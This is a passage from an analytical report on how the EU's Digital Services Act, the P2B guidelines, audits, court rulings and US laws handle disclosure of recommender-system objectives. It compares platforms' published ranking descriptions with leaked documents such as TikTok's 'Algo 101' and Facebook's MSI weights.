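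The European Commission's *Guidelines on ranking transparency pursuant to Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2020) explain this duty in more than a hundred paragraphs. They are not binding, even under the P2B Regulation, but they show how the Commission interpreted almost the same phrase two years before the DSA became law.

On the whole, the Commission's suggestions support the broad reading. It suggests that a company identify its main parameters by considering "what drove the design of the algorithm in the first place", such as a wish to help consumers find local, cheap or high-quality goods. These are design goals rather than inputs. It also suggests that the company describe the internal thinking behind its choice of main parameters and explain how its strategy affects what consumers see. For instance, a shop might boost products it expects to become the next trend.

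These are suggestions, however, and the examples of design goals are all flattering. None describes a marketplace that built its ranking to increase its commission income. The P2B Regulation is stricter about payment. If businesses can pay for a better position, and this is a main parameter, the company must explain the option and its effects on ranking. The Commission says it would also be good practice to explain the business rationale. Article 27 of the DSA has no equivalent passage about payment.

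Under the guidelines, a company must not only list the parameters but also add a "second layer" of explanation based on actual data about how much they matter. A company that names "quality" as a parameter should consider describing exactly what it counts as quality. "Search history" may be too vague if the system uses only certain parts of it, and a company cannot simply say that artificial intelligence determines the order. By these standards, Douyin's statement that it adjusts results to provide "high-quality content" would need much more explanation.

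The Commission expects companies to revise the description after a major alteration that changes the main parameters, even if the change happened gradually as the system learned from new data. Temporary changes can also require a revision. The Commission does not expect companies to publish exact weights, however, and a company could still make a substantial change without revising the description. In the earlier three-video example, a different video ranked first although the main parameters and their order stayed the same.

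Under the guidelines, a company cannot withhold the main parameters just because they are commercially sensitive or because it has never published them before. However, it does not have to reveal its algorithm, or information that would with reasonable certainty allow others to deceive consumers by manipulating the results.

How much of this carries over to Article 27 is debatable. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the two duties overlap, but the P2B rules protect only business users, while the DSA's rules mainly protect consumers. The Commission justifies the level of detail partly on the grounds that professionals want to improve how they present their goods and can follow a more technical text. A social media platform could fairly argue that ordinary users need less technical detail. That is a weak reason to leave out the objective, though, because someone who uses a video app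 every evening has at least as much reason as a hotel owner to know what the ranking is meant to increase.

The EU may repeal the P2B Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). Göhsl's *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026) argues that legislators would first have to renegotiate the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, because it relies on the P2B Regulation to define services such as search engines. The package was still a proposal on 21 October 2026, when the member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on simplifying data, privacy and cyber-reporting rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

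A repeal would leave Article 27 in force. Because it also protects business users, sellers on larger marketplaces would keep a right to some explanation. Website owners who depend on search engines would be worse off because, as Freshfields notes, Article 27's transparency requirement does not apply to search engines. The Commission's guidelines would relate to a repealed law, though a court could still find them useful for understanding a phrase that the DSA repeats.

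### The Court of Justice on "the logic involved"

The EU's highest court considered a related question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know how the credit company had reached its assessment. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

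The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

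The ruling does not apply directly to Article 27, which requires a general description for everyone. The GDPR right belongs to an individual who asks about their own case, and it concerns decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a contract can be such a decision, but placing one video above another usually is not.

Some of the court's reasoning would still be persuasive in a dispute about Article 27, since it supports the view that an explanation must be understandable and describe what the system actually does. The court's approach to trade secrets is harder to apply, because a court can decide to show sensitive material to one customer, but competitors can also read a platform's terms and conditions.

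Even if the ruling applied to feeds, it would probably not reveal the objective. The equivalent explanation might be, "If you had watched fewer cooking videos, this one would have been lower in your feed." This shows the user how their data affected the order under the company's existing scoring rule. To learn about the objective, the user would instead need to know how the feed would have looked if the company had valued viewing time less.

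### How platforms and auditors defined the terms

The first audits under the DSA show how companies dealt with the undefined terms. Ernst & Young, which audited Facebook, said that the law's wording was often ambiguous and that it had to fill the gaps with the company's "own legal determination", benchmarks or definitions. Facebook therefore helped define the standard that its auditor applied. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, quotes this remark and says the approach was common. He considers it an important way to clarify expectations, but found that it made the audits very hard to compare. The definitions of "main parameters" he collected differ considerably.

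| Platform | Definition of "main parameters" | What could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | "broad categories of signals" | A short list of input types, such as a user's interactions |
| Pinterest | those "most significant in determining" recommendations | Unclear, because it nearly repeats the law |
| Snap | "primary factors determining output" | Inputs, but arguably also predicted actions and how much they count |
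| YouTube (Google) | Left undefined | Unclear |
| X | Left undefined | Unclear |

TikTok's definition is close to the narrow reading. A signal is normally something the system observes, such as a like or a completed video, so a company can meet the definition by listing broad categories of signals, without saying what it wants to increase. Snap's definition leaves more room for the broad reading, because the weight on a predicted action helps determine the output.

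The platforms also interpreted the other key phrases differently. Pinterest took plain language to mean avoiding acronyms and technical terms, while TikTok took it to mean text suited to a general audience with different levels of technical skill. For the requirement that controls be "directly and easily accessible", Pinterest specified a pop-up in the relevant part of the app that users could reach with one click. Snap required only that the tools be available to all users. TikTok's definition is redacted in the published report.

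The auditors also tested different things. At YouTube, Ernst & Young compared recommendations before and after a user changed settings, and concluded that the user's choice influenced the main parameters. For Facebook, the same firm looked at a system card, one of the pages on which Meta explains its algorithms, and at sample changes. Pinterest's auditor examined code and model documentation to check that opting out of profiling affected the main parameters. Snap's auditor sampled recommender systems from an inventory and checked whether staff had tested and approved them according to the company's own policies. At X, the auditor could not run the detailed tests it had planned because it lacked the resources.

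Chapman considers YouTube's audit the most robust of these because the auditor looked at what the system actually recommended. That is good evidence of whether a control works, but weaker evidence of whether the description of the feed is accurate. Switching off watch history should change the recommendations whatever weight YouTube gives to viewing time, so the test would have had the same result under very different objectives. Pinterest's auditor had access to better evidence for checking the description, since code and model documentation can show which predictions a system combines and how, but used it to check the effect of the opt-out.

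It is also unclear what the auditors compared the published parameters with. Chapman could not tell from the reports whether they considered input data, predictions, scores or weights when they assessed which criteria were most significant. He works at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which later published the *Better Feeds* proposals, and wants a common definition of main parameters that covers "input data, values, and weights".

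A more critical assessment, *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), studied the first-round audit reports for YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in all. It found that the Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical in their methods and conclusions, although the platforms have different users and patterns of use. YouTube's auditors reported that users' choices influenced the recommendations but gave no measure of how much, so a setting that changed one post in a hundred might have passed.

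TikTok's auditor, KPMG, was more open about the limits of its work. It said it could not determine whether changing the options had properly altered the recommendations throughout the audit period, because it could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its systems. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. They worry that this rewards unsupported confidence. The pattern is worrying, but it rests on four reports, and only TikTok's came from KPMG, so the difference could reflect how cautious the two firms are.

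Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to methods that accountants developed for more stable systems. The auditors inspected records, interviewed staff, observed procedures and sometimes repeated them. These methods can show that a control worked on a particular day, but a feed may work differently a week later. The EU's audit rules add little precision because they require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable without setting thresholds. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also simulate users and observe how the algorithm responds.

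Simulated users would help to check the controls, but inspecting company documents may be a better way to find the objective. The launch metric is in the documents that staff use to decide whether to keep a change. An auditor could ask for a sample of these decisions, list the results that persuaded the company, and compare the list with the reasons in its terms and conditions. Auditors already do this kind of inspection, but they have little reason to do it for Article 27 as long as "main parameters" can mean broad categories of signals.

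### Enforcement of Article 27

Early enforcement did little to settle what "main parameters" means. In March 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against the shopping platform AliExpress for suspected breaches of provisions including Article 27. In June 2025 the Commission accepted commitments from AliExpress and made them legally binding. They cover the transparency of its recommender systems, along with advertising, complaints, the tracing of sellers and researchers' access to data. The Commission can fine AliExpress if it breaks them.

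The commitments gave the Commission something it could enforce without a long dispute. But accepting them closed that part of the case without a finding that the original descriptions broke the law. Other platforms therefore did not learn whether a list of inputs is enough or whether the reasons must include an objective. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, did not answer this question either, because it concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

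In October 2024 the Commission also used its power to demand information, asking YouTube and Snapchat for details of the parameters their algorithms use to recommend content, as part of its work on risks such as harm to mental health. Both already had to publish their main parameters. The request suggests that the published texts were not detailed enough to assess those risks, though it doesn't prove they were inadequate, since a regulator would naturally want more than the public gets.

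The part of the article about controls is easier to enforce. In October 2025, in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a direct and simple way to choose a feed that does not rely on profiling, and to stop the apps from switching back to the default. A judge can see whether a button is easy to find and whether the choice lasts. It would be much harder for an outside group to prove that the reasons in Meta's terms and conditions are not the real ones, because Meta holds the evidence.

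### Disclosure laws in the United States

Minnesota has gone further than Article 27 in some respects. Its Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, passed in 2024 and in force since July 2025, requires platforms to explain how they assess users' views of content quality and how they use those assessments in ranking. Platforms must also describe large product experiments and publish the results, including the effects on how much people engage with content that users consider high or low in quality.

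This comes closer to revealing the launch metric than a list of parameters does. If a company tested a change, found that people saw more posts they considered poor, and kept the change anyway, readers could infer that some other result mattered more to it. They still might not learn which one, because the company can publish the results the law specifies without saying which result led it to keep the change. Volume could also be a problem. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that large platforms run so many experiments that even a small fraction would make a very long document.

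American disclosure laws also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel companies to speak as well as to silence them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (September 2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state on their content policies. The reports had to include whether and how the companies defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with such posts. The court found that these provisions were probably unconstitutional because they compelled companies to express opinions on politically contested subjects and the state could have pursued transparency by narrower means. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

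The decision does not rule out every duty to explain a feed. American courts are more willing to accept a requirement to publish factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own services. A statement such as "Our system predicts how long you will watch" seems to qualify, but a company's definition of extremism does not. Minnesota's law falls in between. Quality is a matter of opinion, but the law concerns users' opinions, so the company does not have to adopt the state's idea of quality or defend its own.

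A platform would probably reply that its ranking is editorial judgement, and that the state may not force it to justify that judgement. The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when it treated the selection and ordering of posts under a platform's own content standards as expression. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave. Minnesota is outside the Ninth Circuit, so courts there can consider *Bonta* but do not have to follow it. A law that required a company only to name its launch metrics would be easier to defend than California's was, because the company would be stating a fact about how it made its decisions, not an opinion on which posts are good.

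## What platforms' published descriptions say about the objective

Large platforms publish long lists of the actions their systems predict, but leave out how much each action counts. None of the seven descriptions in the table below includes scoring weights or identifies a launch metric, though for Douyin this is based on press reports of the text. Most include a business goal, but in terms so general that they would fit almost any feed.

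Meta explains each of its recommenders on a "system card". Its overview, *Our approach to explaining ranking*, linked to 30 of these cards at the end of 2023. The two in the table, *Facebook Feed AI system* and *Instagram Feed AI system*, date from June 2026. The other texts are a YouTube help page for creators, a 2024 explanation by TikTok, X's *Our approach to recommendations* and a page from the music service Spotify, updated in March 2026. The Douyin entries rely on Pandaily's *Douyin’s Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025) and a quotation from Feng in *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*.

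| Service | Levels of objective stated | Numbers | Order of importance | Dates of changes | Quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Prediction targets, general goal | About 500 posts scored, no weights | Three broad groups, on a separate page | Latest update only | "predicting what you will find most valuable and relevant" |
| Instagram | Prediction targets, general goal | About 500 posts scored, no weights | None | Latest update only | "How likely the first post you see is to keep you spending time" |
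| YouTube | General goal, some prediction targets, one metric of unclear role | No weights | Main input for two parts of the site | Some, in a 2021 article | "Maximize long-term viewer satisfaction" |
| TikTok | Prediction targets, general goals | None | None | None | "how likely you are to interact with each of those videos" |
| X | Actions used in training, general goal | No weights | Denies a fixed order | None | "no one signal is statically assigned a greater weight" |
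| Spotify | General goal, some commercial aims | None | Names one input as most important | Latest update only | "your taste profile is the most important input" |
| Douyin | Prediction targets, form of the scoring rule, general goals | No values | None reported | One past change, undated | "correlations between user behaviour and content features" |

### Detailed predictions, missing weights

On the Facebook card, Meta lists ten "significant" predictions and a few of the inputs behind each. The predictions include how likely you are to scroll past a post and how long you will stay on an outside website after clicking a link. The system uses the predictions to calculate a "relevance score" for each post and sorts the posts by it. Meta doesn't explain how the predictions combine into this score, or whether a high value for each one moves a post up or down. A high chance of scrolling past presumably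 moves a post down, but it is harder to guess what Meta does with the chance that you will open the list of people who liked the post.

The Instagram card comes closer to revealing an objective, perhaps by accident. One of the ten predictions it lists is whether the first post will keep a user in the feed for the rest of the session. Instagram would have little reason to predict this unless it cared how long sessions last, so session time is probably one of the things it tries to increase.

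Another prediction is "How likely you are to enjoy this post". The inputs Meta lists for it include whether you like, comment on or reshare the post, and how long you spend on it. But the system has to predict this before you see the post, so these cannot be ordinary inputs. They look more like the definition of "enjoy" that engineers used to label the training data. If so, enjoyment means reacting to a post or spending a long time on it, probably compared with what is normal for that type of media.

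Meta also says that the Instagram card covers only posts from accounts the reader follows, and that a different system selects suggested posts. Yet it lists "Whether the post is a recommended post" as an input to six of the ten predictions. That input would be pointless if the models never scored recommended posts, so either they do score them or the list is wrong.

Of these texts, a longer Meta page on the Facebook feed comes closest to ranking the predictions. Meta says it uses more than 100 prediction models and sorts the main ones into three groups, according to how well they indicate that a post is valuable and how often they affect the order of posts. The first group includes predictions of clicks, shares and viewing time, while the chance that a user would call a post "worth your time" in a survey is in the second. This is informative because Meta says its overall goal is to make the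 app valuable to people in the long term, and a survey answer measures value more directly than a click does.

The groups are still a poor substitute for weights. A model that applies only to fundraisers will rarely be used, but it could decide the order of posts when it is. Within each group, Meta lists the models alphabetically. It gives the direction of effect for a few, saying that predicted hides, reports and angry reactions all lower a post's ranking.

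When Meta launched the cards, it said that the categories of inputs it was releasing covered "the vast majority" of those used to rank posts from a user's own connections (Meta, *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, 2023). A description can therefore cover almost all the inputs and still reveal little about the objective.

TikTok's system predicts whether you will like, share, finish or skip a video, among other actions, and combines the predictions into one score. TikTok similarly does not explain how it combines them. It describes the score both as the likelihood that you will interact with a video and as a measure of how well the video matches your preferences. The two can differ because people also comment on videos that annoy them.

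X says it continuously trains its ranking model, a neural network, on likes, reposts and replies to give users "a positive experience" (X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*). It also says that no signal has a "statically" greater weight. That is hard to reconcile with its released code, in which Social Media Today reported a weight of 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The word "statically" may allow for weights that change over time or differ between users, but an ordinary reader would probably conclude that all signals count equally.

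### Goals and measures

YouTube's goal of long-term viewer satisfaction is less vague than the others because the company once explained how it measures satisfaction. In a 2021 article, YouTube described "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they consider worth watching. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five. A model predicts the ratings other viewers would have given, and YouTube holds back some real answers to check the predictions.

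This definition is precise, but the article doesn't say whether a new version of the recommender must increase valued watchtime before YouTube adopts it. A one-page summary by YouTube adds other measures, including click-through rate and average view duration, without explaining which takes priority when they conflict.

The 2021 article reveals more about the past. It reports that when YouTube began using watch time in its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, but YouTube kept the change. This suggests that the number of views did not decide the matter. The article also gives a target of keeping views from recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the rules, below 0.5% of all views on YouTube. An auditor with access to the data could check whether YouTube met this target, provided its definition of "borderline" stayed the same.

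YouTube tells viewers that the homepage relies mainly on their watch history, while the "Up Next" list relies mainly on the video being played. Viewers can learn from this which input matters most in each place, but not whether YouTube prefers a long viewing to a high rating.

Spotify is unusually open about how money affects its recommendations. It says that listener satisfaction comes first, but that the cost of content, or whether Spotify can make money from it, may also influence what it recommends. In its Discovery Mode, artists and labels can mark songs as a priority, which makes Spotify more likely to recommend them, and Spotify takes a commission on the resulting streams. These disclosures reveal part of the business goal, but not how large the boost is.

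Diantao, Alibaba's app for shopping through live video, is at the other extreme. In its explanation of its algorithms, *点淘算法原理及信息处理情况说明*, the "purpose" entry for recommendations says only that they show users livestreams or videos. Like Amap's entry about points of interest, this describes a function that the app would have whatever it optimised.

### Douyin's formula without its values

On 30 March 2025, Douyin's president, Han Shangyou, announced the Safety and Trust Center, a website about how the app recommends and moderates videos. TechNode notes that this followed the government campaign on algorithms that began in November 2024. Chinese coverage, such as that by Ganhuoku, described it as the first time Douyin had published the principles of its algorithm. Douyin's 2022 filing had in fact already listed several of the actions it predicts. What seems to be new is the form of the scoring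 rule:

predicted probability of an action × value of that action = priority of the video

According to Pandaily, the actions include liking, sharing, saving and finishing a video, as well as later behaviour such as returning to a saved video or searching for related content. Some actions, such as marking a video "Not interested", have a negative value. The reported rule covers only one action, but when there are several, the system presumably adds up the products.

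A reader can infer from this that the order of the feed depends on how much Douyin values each action, as well as on what users do. The reader can also infer that video A will score higher than video B, whatever the exact values are, if A is more likely to get each action with a positive value and less likely to get each action with a negative one.

Most choices between videos involve a trade-off, however. Suppose these are the predictions for a short clip and a longer tutorial:

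| | Chance that the user finishes it | Chance that the user saves it |
|---|---|---|
| Short clip | 60% | 2% |
| Tutorial | 20% | 8% |

The clip leads by 0.40 on finishing and the tutorial by 0.06 on saving, so the tutorial ranks first only if a save is worth more than about 6.7 times as much as a completed viewing (0.40 ÷ 0.06). The published rule is true whether Douyin values a save at five completed viewings, which puts the clip first, or at ten, which puts the tutorial first.

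Douyin apparently changed its system because of this kind of trade-off. Pandaily reports that the algorithm mainly optimised the completion rate in the early days, when most videos lasted 15 seconds. Cognitive Technology Team's *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, a summary of an article on Douyin's site, explains that good medium-length videos can lose out because fewer people finish them. Douyin therefore disclosed the direction of the change in its objective, which is more than Meta's cards or TikTok's explanation do. But neither report gives the date or size of the change, so a reader cannot tell whether it was enough to put the tutorial first.

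Douyin could fix this without publishing its internal figures. Only the ratios between the values affect the order of the videos, since multiplying every value by ten leaves the order unchanged. A table that set a like at 1 and gave the values of other actions relative to it would be enough to work out the example above.

Such a table might still not be enough to reproduce the real feed. According to the Cognitive Technology Team's summary, Douyin's scores also include creators' earnings and the health of the platform's "ecosystem". Neither is a viewer's action, so they fit the published rule only if the value of a like varies between videos. The summary is second-hand, and the original article may be clearer.

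The summary also describes the aim as a "win-win" for users, creators and the platform. This leaves open what happens when their interests conflict, for example when a video keeps people in the app but they later regret watching it. The reports mention no launch metric that would show how such conflicts are resolved.

In March 2026 Douyin added an interactive demonstration to the site. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, visitors can turn the hand of an "interest clock" to see how recommendations vary with the time of day, and move a slider that adds randomness to make the list more varied. Huanqiu doesn't mention a slider for the value of a like or a completed view. Such a slider would have shown visitors how the objective affects the order of recommendations. The site had received more than two million visits in just under a year, which is a small number for an app that Feng reports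 has more than 600 million daily users.

### Reviews of the published texts

Formal content analyses of these descriptions seem scarce. In *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, a 2024 workshop paper, Reviglio and Fabbri reviewed how very large platforms had implemented the EU's rules on recommenders. They discuss two examples, Instagram and TikTok, and do not use a coding scheme. They found that both companies explained their parameters, Instagram in more detail, but let users change them only through tools such as keyword filters and the option of a non-personalised feed. Both also put their explanations on separate pages linked from the terms and conditions, which Reviglio and Fabbri think may not satisfy Article 27.

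Reviglio and Fabbri warn of "transparency washing", in which a company publishes explanations that make it look accountable without giving users any real power. They call their analysis preliminary, and its two examples show that the risk exists but not how common it is. Because they focused mainly on user control, they did not check whether the explanations included weights or metrics.

Moehring and colleagues reviewed platforms' disclosures in 2025. They found a lot of detail about inputs, less about predictions, and nothing about the weights on the predictions or the metrics that companies use to judge their systems. Only TikTok and Snap said which inputs count most, and both put engagement first. The review summarised the disclosures as a group rather than scoring each one, so it is less useful for comparing companies.

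Their conclusion mostly matches the texts in the table, but Facebook's three groups give a little information about the relative importance of predictions, and YouTube's article on valued watchtime defines a metric. However, that article is a blog post rather than part of YouTube's terms and conditions, and YouTube could stop using the metric without having to revise the article.

### The reasons for stopping short

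Companies often explain the lack of detail by saying that their systems keep changing. Meta warns that its models "change frequently", and YouTube says it has no "recipe book" to publish. But goals and metrics change less often than weights. YouTube says its main measure changed from clicks to watch time in 2012 and only later to valued watchtime. Reporting weights only by quarter, as Moehring and colleagues propose, would also require fewer revisions than listing exact numbers.

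Moehring and colleagues want people to be able to compare designs over time, which is possible only if earlier versions remain available or the company records what it changed. Meta dates the latest update on each card but doesn't say what is new. Since it already revises the cards, listing each prediction it adds or drops would take little extra work.

Another objection is that the importance of each factor depends on the user. YouTube gives the example of someone who shares every video they watch, even those they rate badly, and says its system will learn not to rely much on that person's shares. But a single set of weights for all users could have the same effect. If the system predicts a 90% chance that this person will share any given video, sharing adds the same amount to every video's score and does not affect the order. YouTube may also vary the weights by user, but its example doesn't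 show this. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms publish their overall weights, along with separate weights for any age group, region or other group for which they adjust the ranking. That would work less well for a platform that learned different weights for every individual.

Meta makes a narrower argument about manipulation. It says it deliberately gives less information about the signals that identify problematic content, "to guard against bad actors". Moehring and colleagues want companies to disclose all the data that goes into ranking, including the inputs to any other model whose output the ranking uses. Disclosing a spam detector's inputs could help spammers avoid detection, so Meta has a good case for an exception.

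The case for withholding the weights on likes and comments is weaker. Moehring and colleagues point out that creators already ask their followers for likes and messages because they believe the algorithm rewards these signals. Publishing the weights would replace some of this guesswork with better information, which would help honest creators as well as manipulative ones.

Companies can also cite trade secrecy. Quarterly reporting would partly address this concern for weights, but Moehring and colleagues accept that the metrics for judging product teams can be commercially sensitive too. If a team's target for the next quarter mentions an unlaunched feature, publishing the target would reveal the feature to competitors. Moehring and colleagues would make publication the default and let the authorities grant exceptions. However, secrecy cannot explain why the Instagram card omits the form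 of the scoring formula, because Chen and colleagues, who are engineers at Meta, have already published it.

Meta could add weights to the longer Facebook page, which it already publishes for people who want more detail, without making its cards any harder to read. It has good reason to keep the cards simple, because it says it wrote them for experts and non-experts alike, and few users would want to read about 100 models.

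Moehring and colleagues recognise that too much information can also be a problem, because platforms may track hundreds or thousands of metrics and a full list would not reveal which ones matter when they conflict. They therefore focus on the few results that a company uses to judge the teams responsible for the recommender, and perhaps to set their pay. A team judged only on time spent would have little reason to improve survey ratings if doing so reduced that time, whatever goal the company had published.

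Platforms would also have to explain how they measure long-term value to users, including how they calculate it, which groups of users it covers and over what period. Each platform could choose its own measure. YouTube could comply by publishing its current definition of valued watchtime, and Meta would have to explain what it means by "valuable for people in the long-term". Moehring and colleagues suggest that public authorities could check such claims with independent surveys of users on different platforms, which would not require access to company data. Regulators in the United Kingdom and Australia already survey people about their experiences online.

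## Published descriptions compared with leaked and court documents

Outsiders can occasionally compare what a platform told the public with what its staff wrote internally at about the same time. For TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, the internal documents mostly fill gaps in the public account rather than contradict it. They usually supply two things that the published descriptions visibly omit: how much each action counts and which results the company uses to judge its feed. Clear falsehoods are rarer, and the best-documented one was a remark to a news site, not part of a formal description.

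### TikTok's explanation and "TikTok Algo 101"

TikTok's (2020) explanation of the For You feed, published in June of that year, lists three groups of factors: what users do, such as liking a video or following an account; details of the video, such as its captions and sounds; and device and account settings. TikTok said that it weighted these factors "based on their value to a user". It also said that finishing a longer video counts for more than living in the same country as its creator, and that settings count for less than the other groups.

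In December 2021 The New York Times reported on an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101", which engineers in Beijing had written for non-technical colleagues. TikTok confirmed that it was authentic. Gizmodo reproduces the scoring formula from the Times report:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that P and E are predictions and V is the value TikTok puts on each outcome. On that reading, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum:

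| Term | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| P(like) × V(like) | chance that the user likes the video, times the value of a like |
| P(comment) × V(comment) | chance that the user comments, times the value of a comment |
| E(playtime) × V(playtime) | expected viewing time, times the value of that time |
| P(play) × V(play) | chance that the user plays the video at all, times the value of a play |

The reports give no figure for any V, and the engineers called the equation "highly simplified", so even the leak did not reveal the scoring weights. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the Times, called the method "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff" (quoted in FlowingData, 2021). The engineers suggested that Douyin's recommender was similar, and Douyin itself published a rule of the same form in 2025.

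The leak revealed more about the algorithm's higher-level goals. Gizmodo quotes the Times as reporting that the company's "ultimate goal" was to add daily active users, and that the feed optimised for two related measures, retention (whether users come back) and time spent. In a flowchart, the engineers showed likes, comments and video quality feeding into those two measures. The Times article itself, Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind*, lists four goals for the algorithm: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value".

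In its 2020 explanation, TikTok mentioned none of this and gave its mission as inspiring creativity and bringing joy. The phrase "value to a user" now looks like the most misleading part of the text, because two of the four internal goals concern someone other than the user. But the phrase isn't provably false, since TikTok could reply that people return to an app because they value it.

The two accounts also give different reasons for varying the videos users see. TikTok told the public that unfamiliar videos help people discover new creators and perspectives, and help the system learn what is popular. According to *Tiktok algorithm explained leak how it works* (2021), the engineers wrote that a user who kept seeing the same kind of video would "quickly get bored and close the app". Both reasons could be true, but only the second shows that variety helps TikTok keep users in the app.

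TikTok's public explanation was therefore general about the weights and incomplete about the business goal and its underlying measures. None of its factual statements conflict with the reported parts of the leaked document. The leak came eighteen months after the explanation, so some details may have changed. TikTok's later text discloses more about prediction, including a "prediction score" for each video, but still gives no target for retention or time spent.

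### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that get people talking to one another. Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends, and warned publishers that their reach might fall. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

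Documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 include the points behind the phrase, which staff shortened to MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, and Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, give almost the same list for the launch:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
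| Reply to an event invitation | 15 according to Metz; 5 or 30, depending on the type, according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook could multiply the total according to how close the two people were, for example by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. Before any multiplier, four significant comments (120 points) outweighed 100 likes, but the same comments between strangers were worth only 36 points. The leak supports Facebook's public claim that it favoured interaction between people who know each other.

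According to Metz, Facebook chose these numbers in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. Staff also examined experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to estimate how many more posts their authors would then write. The weights therefore partly reflected what keeps people posting, as well as what they find meaningful. Article 27 of the DSA now seems to call for this kind of reason for "relative importance", but Mosseri's announcement doesn't give one.

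The announcement also omitted a business reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and Hagey and Horwitz report that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Zuckerberg wrote that the change would be good for "our business over the long term", but he did not say that the company was trying to reverse a decline.

Internally, Facebook used MSI to decide which changes to launch as well as to guide ranking. One team proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. In April 2020 its leader recorded Zuckerberg's answer: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In an undated experiment plan, Facebook staff also listed "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". Sessions seem to have mattered more, since Metz reports that in early 2019 the ranking team judged MSI "no longer an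 effective tactic for growing sessions". The published goal, MSI, was therefore presumably a means to a further goal that Facebook had not published.

Facebook also left out the boost for reshares. It had told users that it predicted which posts they would want to discuss with friends, but it was also predicting whether people further down a chain of reshares would comment or share. By the end of September 2018, it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more recommended video, after finding that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. Mosseri's announcement mentioned no differences between countries.

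The 2018 announcement described the weights only in general terms and gave an incomplete account of the launch metric and the business goal, but it has not been shown to be false. Zuckerberg's forecast that time on the platform would fall is harder to judge. Hagey and Horwitz report that it did, while Metz cites an internal note crediting MSI with raising the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. These may be different measures.

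Facebook's description of its emoji reactions is the clearest case of a misleading statement. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that the company told the news site Mashable in 2017 that reactions counted "a little more than likes", when they counted five times as much. "A little" is imprecise, but few people would use it for a factor of five.

Facebook changed the weights several times over the next three years:

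| Period | Value of a reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 for all reactions |
| 2018, after the first cut | 4 for all reactions |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 for all reactions |
| From September 2020 | 0 for "angry", 2 for "love" and "sad" |

The sentence "We prioritise posts that spark conversations" would have been equally true in every row.

Staff had pressed for some of these changes. In November 2018 one researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when they drew more negative comments. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the new ranking rewarded attacks, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative. The parties had an interest in blaming the algorithm, but Facebook's own data scientists also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among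 reshares.

In July 2020, Facebook staff choosing between a weight of 0 and 0.5 for the angry reaction asked the communications department which was "more externally defendable". This is weak evidence about disclosure, but it suggests that employees had considered how a secret weight would look in public. After Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

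Facebook disputed the conclusions journalists drew from the documents, but not the weights. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account. She also said that the company had tested several versions. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that a dedicated team worked to limit this.

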